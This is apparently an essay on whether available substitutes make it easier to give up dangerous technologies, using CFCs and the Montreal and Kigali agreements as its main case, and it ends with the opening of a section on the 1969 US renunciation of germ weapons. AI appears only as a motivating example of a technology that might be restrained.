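# Availability of substitutes as a condition for forgoing a technology

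## What a substitute is and how one can make restraint easier

People sometimes give up a useful technology because it is dangerous. Manufacturers stopped making chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-depleting gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and the United States renounced germ weapons in 1969. One explanation is that the people who made these decisions had another gas or another weapon to use instead. If that is right, the chances of stopping any dangerous technology, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), depend partly on whether something else could do its work at a bearable price.

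Restraint, or forgoing a technology, is a decision not to develop, keep or use something that one could have. A country that has no bomb because it lacks the engineers to build one is not showing restraint. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a short history of such decisions, defines restraint more strictly, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The looser definition is more useful because governments often ban things and later lift the ban.

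A substitute is anything that does enough of a technology's work for its users to manage without it, whether or not it resembles the original. Tickner and Schifano (2014) take a similar approach to chemical safety in *Functional Substitution*, recommending that the search for safer options start from the function, end use or service a chemical provides. For example, a printed receipt gives a customer proof of purchase, and an e-mail gives the same proof without paper. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* also includes organisational measures in its definition, so a change in working habits can be a substitute.

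### Drop-ins, different means and safer versions

A drop-in replacement works in existing equipment with little or no change, which keeps down the switching cost, the one-off cost of new equipment, testing and training. But a replacement similar to the original tends to share its dangers. Thermal paper for till receipts used to contain bisphenol A, which disrupts hormones, and the easiest replacement was bisphenol S. Zhenova recounts in *How do you substitute a chemical or material* that the two were practically identical, and so were their effects on hormones. This is the textbook case of regrettable substitution, in which the replacement for a harmful technology does serious harm of its own. ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, warns more generally that drop-ins with similar structures are often the easiest substitutes but not always much safer.

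Other substitutes reach the same end by different means. Goulet, in *The Role of Alternative Technologies in the Enactment of (Dis)continuities*, studies biocontrol, the use of living things or natural substances against crop pests. Farmers can release trichogramma, tiny insects that lay their eggs in the eggs of the corn borer moth and stop them from hatching. They then need no synthetic insecticide, but they have to farm differently. Chemicals kill nearly the whole pest population quickly, keep well in storage and work in most climates, whereas biocontrol products act slowly, often kill fewer pests, and may fail outside the conditions that suit them. Switching to biocontrol removes the insecticide's danger, but it is difficult and leaves farmers with somewhat weaker pest control.

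A safer version keeps the technology and removes or weakens the dangerous feature. Permissive action links, locks introduced in the 1960s, made nuclear weapons harder to misuse without making them less destructive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls measures like these safety technologies and distinguishes them from substitutes. The distinction is less sharp for the user. When a hospital replaces an old scanner with one that uses a lower radiation dose, the new scanner is both a safer version of the technology and a substitute for the old scanner.

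### The loss from giving a technology up

The effect of a substitute on the decision is easiest to see as a sum:

*Loss from forgoing = value of the technology − value of the substitute + switching cost*

Giving up the technology makes sense when the loss is smaller than the harm avoided, with both totaled over the same period and in the same unit.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 to its users and does harm of 40. A substitute is worth 80, and switching to it would cost 10. Giving up the technology would then mean a loss of 100 − 80 + 10 = 30, which is less than the harm, so giving it up is better on balance. Without the substitute, the loss would be 100, and keeping the technology would be better. The availability of a substitute can therefore change the decision without anyone changing their mind about how bad the harm is.

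Suppose that a rival keeps the technology and gains an advantage worth 50, which the substitute does nothing to offset. The loss rises to 30 + 50 = 80, and restraint fails again. Making the substitute better at its ordinary work would not be enough, because even a perfect one, worth the full 100 and free to adopt, would leave a loss of 50 against a harm of 40. For restraint to succeed, the original substitute would have to cancel more than 40 of the rival's 50, or the rival would have to give up the technology as well.

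| Situation | Value of technology | Value of substitute | Switching cost | Rival's advantage | Loss | Choice if the harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute exists | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 30 | Give up |
| No substitute | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | Keep |
| Substitute exists, rival keeps the technology | 100 | 80 | 10 | 50 | 80 | Keep |
| Perfect substitute, rival keeps the technology | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Keep |
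| Technology has lost most of its value, no substitute | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | Give up |

Estimating the harm requires as much care as estimating the loss. The firm that makes the decision may bear only 5 of a total harm of 40, and it will then keep the technology even when a good substitute is available. If a rival carries on, one side's restraint may avoid only part of the harm. A country that emits half of a polluting gas can avoid only 20 of the 40 by stopping alone, which is less than a loss of 30. A regrettable substitute also does harm of its own. If that harm is 15, the net harm avoided drops from 40 to 25.

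When nobody has adopted a technology yet, the substitute is usually whatever people already do. They then don't have to switch to anything, which is one reason to expect that refusing a new technology is easier than abandoning an old one.

Moral revulsion, treaty promises and fear of the voters can all move a government. An analyst who already knows the decision could misuse this sum by entering each of them as "harm", in whatever amount makes the result match the decision. No case could then contradict the sum, so it is useful only if somebody could have estimated the figures before knowing the decision.

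### Rival claims about what substitutes do

The claim that people give up a technology when they have a substitute can mean several things, and a case that supports one meaning may count against another.

Politicians often talk as if a substitute were necessary. Goulet cites the French president Emmanuel Macron, who declared in 2017 that France would ban the weedkiller glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found". France had already legislated against another class of pesticides, the neonicotinoids, in 2016, but in September 2020 two ministers presented a bill to allow them again on beet, arguing that the alternatives had failed the growers. Aulagnier (2021), in *Y a-t-il une alternative aux pesticides*, objects that the focus on technical options hid a conflict between the public authorities and scientists. This is a reason for caution about any claim that no alternative exists,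 since the people making it may have a stake in the answer. One clear case of people giving up something valuable without a replacement would refute the claim that a substitute is necessary.

The claim that a substitute is sufficient looks weaker. Biocontrol dates from the end of the 19th century, yet the world market for pesticides is still growing. In Argentina from 2013 and in Brazil from 2019, governments promoted biocontrol as one of several "bioinputs", alongside biological fertilisers. They put offices close to biotechnology and industrial farming in charge of it, rather than the agroecology departments that had long championed it. The officials in charge described a slow transition in which biological and chemical products would coexist. Goulet concludes that the spread of an alternative can support the decline of a problematic technology but can also help that technology last. The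 loss formula assumes that users must choose between the two, but these farmers could use both.

A more modest claim is that substitutes are one of several influences that make restraint easier. This is harder to test because it requires comparing cases that are alike in other respects, and other influences are always present. Public protest is one of them. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case, so the figure is a rough guess. European farmers also still had their conventional seed. The two explanations are compatible, since protest created pressure for a moratorium and having conventional seed made it easier to give in to that pressure.

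Restraint may also lead to the invention of a substitute. This is called induced innovation, and it happens when a rule or a price makes the old technology more expensive or unavailable. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a related effect, the response to press reports in late 2009 of a series of accidents in which CT scanners gave patients too much radiation. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Using US Food and Drug Administration product clearances and patent data, Galasso and Luo found that the alarm led to new technologies for reducing the radiation risk and to more new products. These were responses to perceived risk, not to a ban, and the result was a safer version of the scanner, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a prohibition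 would do.

If bans do lead firms to invent substitutes, a government could reasonably ban a technology before a substitute exists. To estimate how confident it would have to be, using the earlier numbers, let *p* be the probability that a ban produces a substitute worth 80 with a switching cost of 10. The expected loss is 30*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is below 40 only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86%. The required probability is lower if the government can easily reverse a ban that produces no substitute, but firms that expect a reversal have less reason to invent one.

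Finally, the technology may have been losing its value anyway, as in the last row of the table. An army that scraps an obsolete weapon has given up very little, even if it does so publicly. Sandberg suggests that bans on human reproductive cloning held simply because so few people wanted it. The research group AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases from its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This criterion works less well for cases involving substitutes, because a good substitute can itself reduce a technology's value. One then has to determine whether the substitute reduced the value or users had lost interest for unrelated reasons.

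### What writers on restraint say about alternatives

Maas gives the longest list of cases but says very little about substitutes. The list includes most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Sometimes the people in charge thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or "redundant with other technologies", and that clause is all Maas says about redundancy. In other cases the cause was political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few it was genuine worry about risks, treaties or public opinion. Maas also names features that seem to have helped states hold back on their own, but the availability of a substitute is not among them. The features are a long wait for an uncertain benefit with no profitable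 uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion, and AI has these weakly or not at all.

We should not read much into the omission, because the essay is brief, Maas calls it work in progress, and it does not examine what else could have done the job in each case. One of its examples could even suggest a role for substitutes. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Maas does not say whether the applied work made the cancellation easier or the programme had merely disappointed.

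Maas gives a warning that counts against the "losing its value anyway" explanation. Technologies that nobody built leave few traces, and later observers tend to assume that they could never have worked. Some real sacrifices therefore look in hindsight like shrewd decisions to give up something of little value. Maas judges the record of restraint to be imperfect but still better than rational interest would predict. If so, the loss formula should predict too little restraint, because it is a calculation of interest.

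The rival in the third row of the table comes up often in these debates. Maas reports the common view that military and economic competition makes restraint unlikely, because whoever holds back leaves the technology to less scrupulous developers. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, whom Harrison quotes, goes further and says that for general-purpose technologies such as AI "proliferation is the default". Harrison replies that a technology can spread in the long run and still be delayed for years or decades. Harrison adds that lone tinkerers developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, whereas a handful of very large companies build the leading AI models, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide to restraining AI. Neither reply removes the rival's advantage from the calculation, though the small number of developers might make it easier for them to reach an agreement.

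Substitutes are a named category in the literature on differential technological development, the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing defensive, safety or substitute technologies first. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the three categories under a new name. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, defines substitute technologies as those that achieve the same benefits or ends as a risky technology with less risk. Examples are clean energy instead of fossil fuels, and non-viral ways of vaccinating wild animals instead of engineered viruses that spread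 by themselves.

This definition is narrower than the everyday sense in two ways. It requires the same benefits, though users may settle for most of them, and it requires lower risk, so bisphenol S would not qualify. It suits someone choosing what to fund, but it is less suitable for explaining why people gave something up, because they acted on what they believed about the replacement at the time.

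Sandberg's account also shows why the value of a substitute can change over time. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to roughly a tenth of its starting level, so a substitute that was far too expensive when the debate began can be the cheaper option by the end. Supporting a substitute is also politically easier than imposing a ban, because a ban has to bind every developer, while a single willing funder can be enough to get a substitute started.

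Two of the approach's limits bear on AI. Sandberg expects it to fail where the parties see their situation as zero-sum, since restraint by one would then give its rival an advantage. It is also less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee.

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Narrow AI does one task or serves one field, such as predicting protein structures or driving a car. Sandberg thinks that limiting what AI systems may do would sacrifice many of the most valuable applications, and puts more hope in making powerful AI safe. In effect, he prefers a safer version of the same technology to a different means. *Close the Gates* (2023) argues the opposite, that humanity can get nearly all the benefits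 it really wants from tool AI, meaning systems that stay under human direction because their autonomy, generality or capability is limited.

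## Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were themselves a substitute for the toxic or flammable gases used in early refrigerators. Chemists working for General Motors identified them as a safer option in 1928. CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, do not burn, are hardly toxic, and were cheap to make. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, recount how DuPont and other chemical companies spent the next four decades finding more uses for them. CFCs became the propellant in spray cans, the gas that makes the bubbles in plastic foam, and a solvent for cleaning electronics.

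CFCs are also very stable, and this is what makes them dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed what happens when the gases drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule, and the chlorine sets off a pair of reactions:

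*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule (O₃), so one atom can destroy a great many of them. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

CFC emissions harmed everyone, regardless of who released them, so giving up CFCs unilaterally made sense only where a substitute worked nearly as well and cost almost nothing to adopt. One large use of CFCs met that condition.

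### Spray cans, foam, circuit boards and refrigerators

In 1974 hairsprays, deodorants and similar products accounted for about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do. Manufacturers could replace the CFC propellant with hydrocarbons, or sell the same deodorant as a pump spray, a roll-on or a stick. The alternatives were so much cheaper that the Mexican aerosol industry led its own switch. In the United States the consumer-goods company SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and its competitors followed. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols in 1978, almost every American company had already switched. The ban cost very little, so it is weak evidence of what a government can achieve when the substitute is poor.

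Companies in most of Europe had the same alternatives and did not use them at home. After 1978 the European sprays sold in the United States were free of CFCs, yet the European industry went on denying that alternatives were available. Sprays still made up more than a third of world use of ozone-depleting substances in 1987, again weighted by damage. This is good evidence that a cheap substitute is not enough to make an industry give up a technology. Falkner points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that converting a plant to hydrocarbons took a larger initial investment, but American companies had faced the same problem a decade earlier. They had also faced boycotts and the prospect of a ban. Once an international treaty put European companies under similar pressure, they first hoped to replace CFCs directly with HCFC-22, a close chemical relative that does less damage to ozone.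 Then a few firms began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, and the industry moved to hydrocarbons.

CFCs were easier to replace in some foams than in others. Some foam food packaging had never contained them, and chemical companies were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale. After the 1985 news of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, American campaigners targeted the foam boxes used by McDonald's and other fast-food chains. The companies signed an agreement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to stop using CFCs within a year, use HCFC-22 as a stopgap, and move to hydrocarbons as soon as they safely could. Insulating foam took longer, and American refrigerator makers were still using HCFCs in it in the mid-1990s.

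CFCs looked hardest to replace in electronics. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies expected to be harder to replace than the common refrigerants, and the US military required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. Yet in 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based cleaning process that worked as well as CFC-113. Other firms changed the soldering process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning, an idea that Andersen and colleagues trace partly to engineers at a Ford plant in São Paulo. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. In this case the restraint preceded the substitute, which came from the chemical's users while its producers were still searching for a replacement molecule.

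According to Falkner, electronics firms moved quickly because the solvent was a small part of their products' cost, they were used to changing their processes, and they had no close ties to the chemical companies. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers did have such ties, and they waited for their suppliers to find a drop-in substitute. Their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 tonnes in 1990.

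Suppliers searched mainly for molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. If hydrogen replaces one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, a common refrigerant, the result is HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. If hydrogen replaces both, the result is a hydrofluorocarbon, or HFC, which contains no chlorine. The most promising refrigerant of this kind was HFC-134a. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make it on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Car makers had helped by giving the chemical companies a reason to build the first factory. They had jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a in air conditioners as soon as they could get it, although it did not yet have full regulatory approval.

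Refrigerator makers' claim that they had no alternative was only partly true. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons. The big German manufacturers first opposed the idea and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. American health and safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States. Hydrocarbons burn, which was one of the dangers CFCs had removed, so whether a substitute existed depended partly on which risks a regulator would accept. It also depended on the size of the machine, since large commercial systems still relied on HCFCs and HFCs.

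Andersen and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the phase-out, estimate that by 2017 fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting substances in only 15% of the applications that once used them. In the other 85%, users had switched to different technologies, stopped the chemicals from leaking, or dropped the product as frivolous. Histories of the treaty nevertheless focus mostly on the fluorinated substitutes.

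### DuPont's change of position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) draws partly on the recollections of DuPont officials to reconstruct how the company went from defending CFCs to supporting limits on them.

At first DuPont resisted regulation. It asked legislators to wait two or three years for better science, though it also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. According to Falkner, it spent about $70 million searching for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. By the end of the decade its scientists had identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The pressure on DuPont then eased. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone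 from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont withdrew its support for research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

Whether a substitute is too expensive depends on the alternatives, whereas its toxicity does not. A refrigerant that costs five times as much as CFC-12 has almost no buyers while CFC-12 is legal and plentiful, but may have many once CFC-12 is scarce. DuPont could therefore have had a technically adequate substitute in 1980 and still had no reason to finish developing it.

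The CFC business was also doing badly. The collapse of the American aerosol market had left producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices in real terms. European producers faced no aerosol ban at home and kept selling to aerosol makers, and US companies lost an estimated 20% of the global market. This taught DuPont that it could lose business under a rule that did not bind its competitors.

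The discovery of the ozone hole revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model how continued growth in CFC production would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone losses under almost every scenario, and the company concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. It also restarted its research on substitutes that year, before any treaty existed.

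Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had seen a commercial opportunity. Companies expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs. They would be specialty products with higher profit margins, made in small volumes by the few firms with the necessary engineering skill. But customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. The restriction also had to be international, or competitors abroad would go on selling CFCs. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would not gain an advantage from it. A global rule thus addressed both companies' and governments' concerns about rivals who kept the technology.

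Users could pay such prices because CFCs were a small part of the cost of what they sold. If a chemical makes up a share *s* of a product's cost, and its replacement costs *k* times as much, the product's cost rises by *s*(*k* − 1). With a tenfold price, the rise is 9% for a share of 1% and 0.9% for a share of 0.1%. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so even at ten times the price, a kilogram of refrigerant would have cost at most $17.50, little compared with the price of a refrigerator or a car. An EPA team of experts estimated that year that the new chemicals would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs.

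Users worried more about their existing equipment. Billions of dollars' worth of machines ran on CFCs, and a sudden ban could have made them useless. Redesigned compressors were affordable if manufacturers could introduce them along with new models. In the loss formula, the switching cost mattered more than the price of the substitute, and a government could lower the switching cost just by allowing enough time.

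It is hard to say how much the commercial motive mattered. DuPont's managers always insisted that they had followed the science, and one of them told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week in 1988 when the company decided to abandon CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had in effect made that decision in 1986. They explain persuasively why DuPont did not fight regulation, but low profits cannot explain the timing, because CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s. DuPont changed its position only after the ozone hole had made regulation likely. The commercial opportunity was also less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms, which bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, stopped needing a chemical at all, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and limited HCFCs.

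### Whether the substitutes were ready in 1987

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. Many writers have attributed its success to the fact that substitutes for CFCs were already available. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives", and the *New York Times* said much the same in 2002. This explanation fits a model by the economist Scott Barrett, in which countries agree to protect the environment only when doing so is cheap, so a treaty adds little to what they would have done anyway. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought instead that the treaty had pushed companies to do things they had considered impossible two years before.

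The dispute matters for generalising from CFCs to other technologies. If Sunstein is right, the case shows that governments give up a technology once a substitute exists, whereas on Benedick's view they can act first and get the substitute afterwards. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) is the first quantitative test of the two accounts.

Dugoua took 14 molecules that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs, all of them HCFCs or HFCs. For each one, she counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned it each year before and after 1987. A rise after 1987 could reflect general growth in chemical research, so she compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 pollutants whose earlier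 trends were closest to those of the substitutes. The estimate is a difference-in-differences, like Galasso and Luo's for CT scanners.

According to the manuscript the journal accepted in 2023, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year before the treaty. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison, an increase of almost 400%. It appeared in about 2 articles a year before the treaty and, up to 1995, in about 13 more a year than expected, an increase of 576%.

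This method counts a patent several times if it mentions several of the molecules, as many do. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single unit and compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other chemicals chosen to match their history before the treaty. The increases were then 135% for patents, or 84 a year, and 177% for articles. These lower figures are safer to quote, and they still mean that research on substitutes more than doubled.

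Patents show when a company files an invention, which may be long after it made it. A defender of the Sunstein view could therefore argue that DuPont and others, which had worked on substitutes in the 1970s, might have kept finished inventions secret until a treaty made them valuable. Dugoua tested this by looking at the months just after September 1987. Several companies were working on the same molecules, and whoever patented first could shut the others out, so a company with a finished invention would have hurried to file as soon as the treaty created a market. The monthly counts should then show a burst of patents within a few months, but they don't. Patenting rose gradually, and most of the patents of DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, date from 1989 or later. Patenting followed much the same pattern among firms that had never patented anything on these molecules as among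 those that had, and the newcomers filed 43% of the later patents.

Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and Allied filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on certain technologies. That doesn't show they had finished products. Chemists had known most of the substitute molecules for decades, and some of the patents on them go back to the 1930s, but nobody knew how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how well they would work in existing equipment. Their toxicity was uncertain enough that thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up a joint testing programme after the treaty.

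The study probably exaggerates the increase, because 12 of its 14 molecules come from a December 1988 report on the candidates that the industry was by then pursuing. A candidate that had attracted no interest would not be on the list. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that happened to CFCs after 1987, such as new scientific findings and later, stricter agreements, so it does not isolate the effect of the signature. Dugoua did check whether public alarm could be responsible, and found that patents rose sharply even for molecules with purely industrial uses that consumers never see. But counting only 14 molecules leaves out much of the invention that followed the treaty, including water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering and hydrocarbon refrigerators.

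Neither the American aerosol ban nor the boycotts produced a visible increase in patenting on the 14 molecules before 1987. Companies could comply with the ban by selling products such as roll-on deodorant, so they did not need to invent anything. A restriction seems to prompt innovation only when it covers uses that lack adequate substitutes.

Sunstein's description is accurate for spray cans but wrong for refrigerators and circuit boards. In 1987 the producers had identified promising molecules and reasonably expected to turn some of them into products, but they had conceded that this would take about five years. Governments relied on that expectation when they signed the protocol. They were in a better position than a government that bans a technology with no idea what might replace it, though not as good a position as if substitutes had already been on sale.

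### From a 50% cut to a full phase-out

The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, which they could largely do by giving up CFC sprays, recycling refrigerant and repairing leaks. The full ban came later, in stages.

| Meeting | Requirement for CFCs in industrialised countries | Substances added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | The main CFCs, and halons (used in fire extinguishers) |
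| London, 1990 | Full phase-out by 2000 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Earlier phase-out | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons, methyl bromide (a pesticide) |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs |

Dugoua explains the sequence by arguing that each step lowered the cost of the next. Suppose that CFCs do harm of 40, half from uses that are easy to replace and half from uses that are difficult to replace. Giving up the easy uses costs 10, and giving up the difficult ones costs 60. A complete ban would cost 70 and avoid harm of only 40, so governments would refuse it. But they would accept a ban on just the easy uses, since it costs 10 and avoids harm of 20. If that ban also leads companies to do research that lowers the cost of giving up the difficult uses from 60 to 15, a second ban becomes worthwhile. Governments in this example never have to rely on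 an invention that might not arrive. In Barrett's model, only the first agreement is possible, because the cost of cutting pollution is fixed.

Companies had a reason to start replacing the more difficult half of CFC use even though the first treaty did not require it. DuPont and the other producers understood that a cap on production was likely to lead to a phase-out, and customers in growing markets would not stay with a chemical that might run short.

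New scientific findings helped move governments from a 50% cut to a phase-out. Soon after the signing, research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, which tied the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Falkner argues that the science did not force this decision, since DuPont could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most CFC users did. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst went further and promised to stop by 1995, though it gave up little, since CFCs brought in only about 0.5% of its turnover. These promises made it hard for other companies to claim that a phase-out was impossible, and governments agreed to one in London in June 1990.

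Falkner also objects to the idea that the treaty simply forced the technology into existence. Electronics firms got rid of CFCs years before refrigerator makers did, though both were subject to the same treaty. This is a fair correction to any account that credits the treaty alone, but it is compatible with Dugoua's findings. The treaty gave every industry a reason to look for substitutes, and how fast each moved depended on its suppliers, habits and technical problems.

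Two provisions dealt with countries that might have carried on using CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out of it and threatened to ban trade in products made with them, so a country could not expect to profit by attracting the industry that others had given up. Developing countries objected that industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem, and that the substitutes were expensive and controlled by a few Western companies. But consumption in the developing world was growing fast enough to undo the treaty, so the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching for developing countries. Developing countries also wanted the chemical companies to be required to license their technology, but governments rejected this.

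The fund directly reduces a poor country's loss from forgoing CFCs, because others pay the cost of switching. Nearly every country faced both the offer of money and the trade restrictions, so it is difficult to tell which did more to get countries to join. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified it.

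### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a traps more than a thousand times as much heat over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists said as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable, and people were already raising concerns about HFCs and global warming. Falkner writes that officials and companies in North America and Europe largely ignored these warnings because they wanted drop-in replacements on the market quickly. By 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year.

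The move to HFCs was a regrettable substitution, though a milder one than replacing bisphenol A with bisphenol S, which kept the original danger. HFCs removed the danger to ozone and were also better for the climate, because CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases. CFC-12 has about 10,200 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, weight for weight. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that phasing out ozone-depleting substances had a climate benefit of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2010, five to six times the first-period target of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time. The substitution was regrettable mainly in uses where something better was available. An international assessment in 2005 found that HFCs could end up in applications that had environmentally superior alternatives, and the German refrigerators are an obvious example.

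In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a note for the tenth anniversary, most industrialised countries must reduce production and consumption by 85% from their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. Ten very hot developing countries in the Middle East and South Asia have until 2047 to reach 85%. The Ozone Secretariat explained in a draft of the note that these countries have more time because some of the alternatives to HFCs work less well in high temperatures.

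One projection had annual HFC emissions almost tripling without the Kigali Amendment, from 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. Instead, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. Manufacturers have invested in hydrocarbons, ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of fluorinated gases. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

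Funding is less certain. Before that month's meeting of the parties, again in Kigali, the treaty's expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to a second report from allAfrica. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is only 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate. Developing countries have most of their HFC reductions still ahead of them, so a shortfall would raise their switching costs just as their obligations begin to take effect. The parties also have a problem monitoring HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22. The emissions that countries report do not match atmospheric measurements.

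A few uses, such as aircraft fire-suppression systems, still have no good replacement. Asthma inhalers are difficult because any new propellant has to meet strict safety standards. The Kigali schedule does not require these uses to end, since its final step still permits 15% to 20% of baseline consumption.

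## The United States gives up germ weapons, 1969–1970

Companies that stopped using CFCs still needed another way to keep food cold or clean circuit boards, but a government that gives up a weapon may not need a similar one. Much of a weapon's purpose is to deter attack, and a very different weapon may do that just as well.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons, which use living microbes to spread disease. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War, and by then it also had a vast nuclear arsenal. A common explanation is that it gave up germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified papers with comments, calls this explanation "popular but insufficient". Mauroni is a former Army chemical officer who thinks that both chemical and germ weapons were useful,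 but the papers support much of the criticism of this explanation.

### The review and the meeting of 18 November

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the US chemical and germ weapons programmes in April 1969. He expected criticism of them to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, shared the concern and ordered the review in May. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), he asked officials to examine the threat from such weapons, what the United States might use them for, and its position on arms control. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but officials compared them with chemical and germ weapons over the following months.

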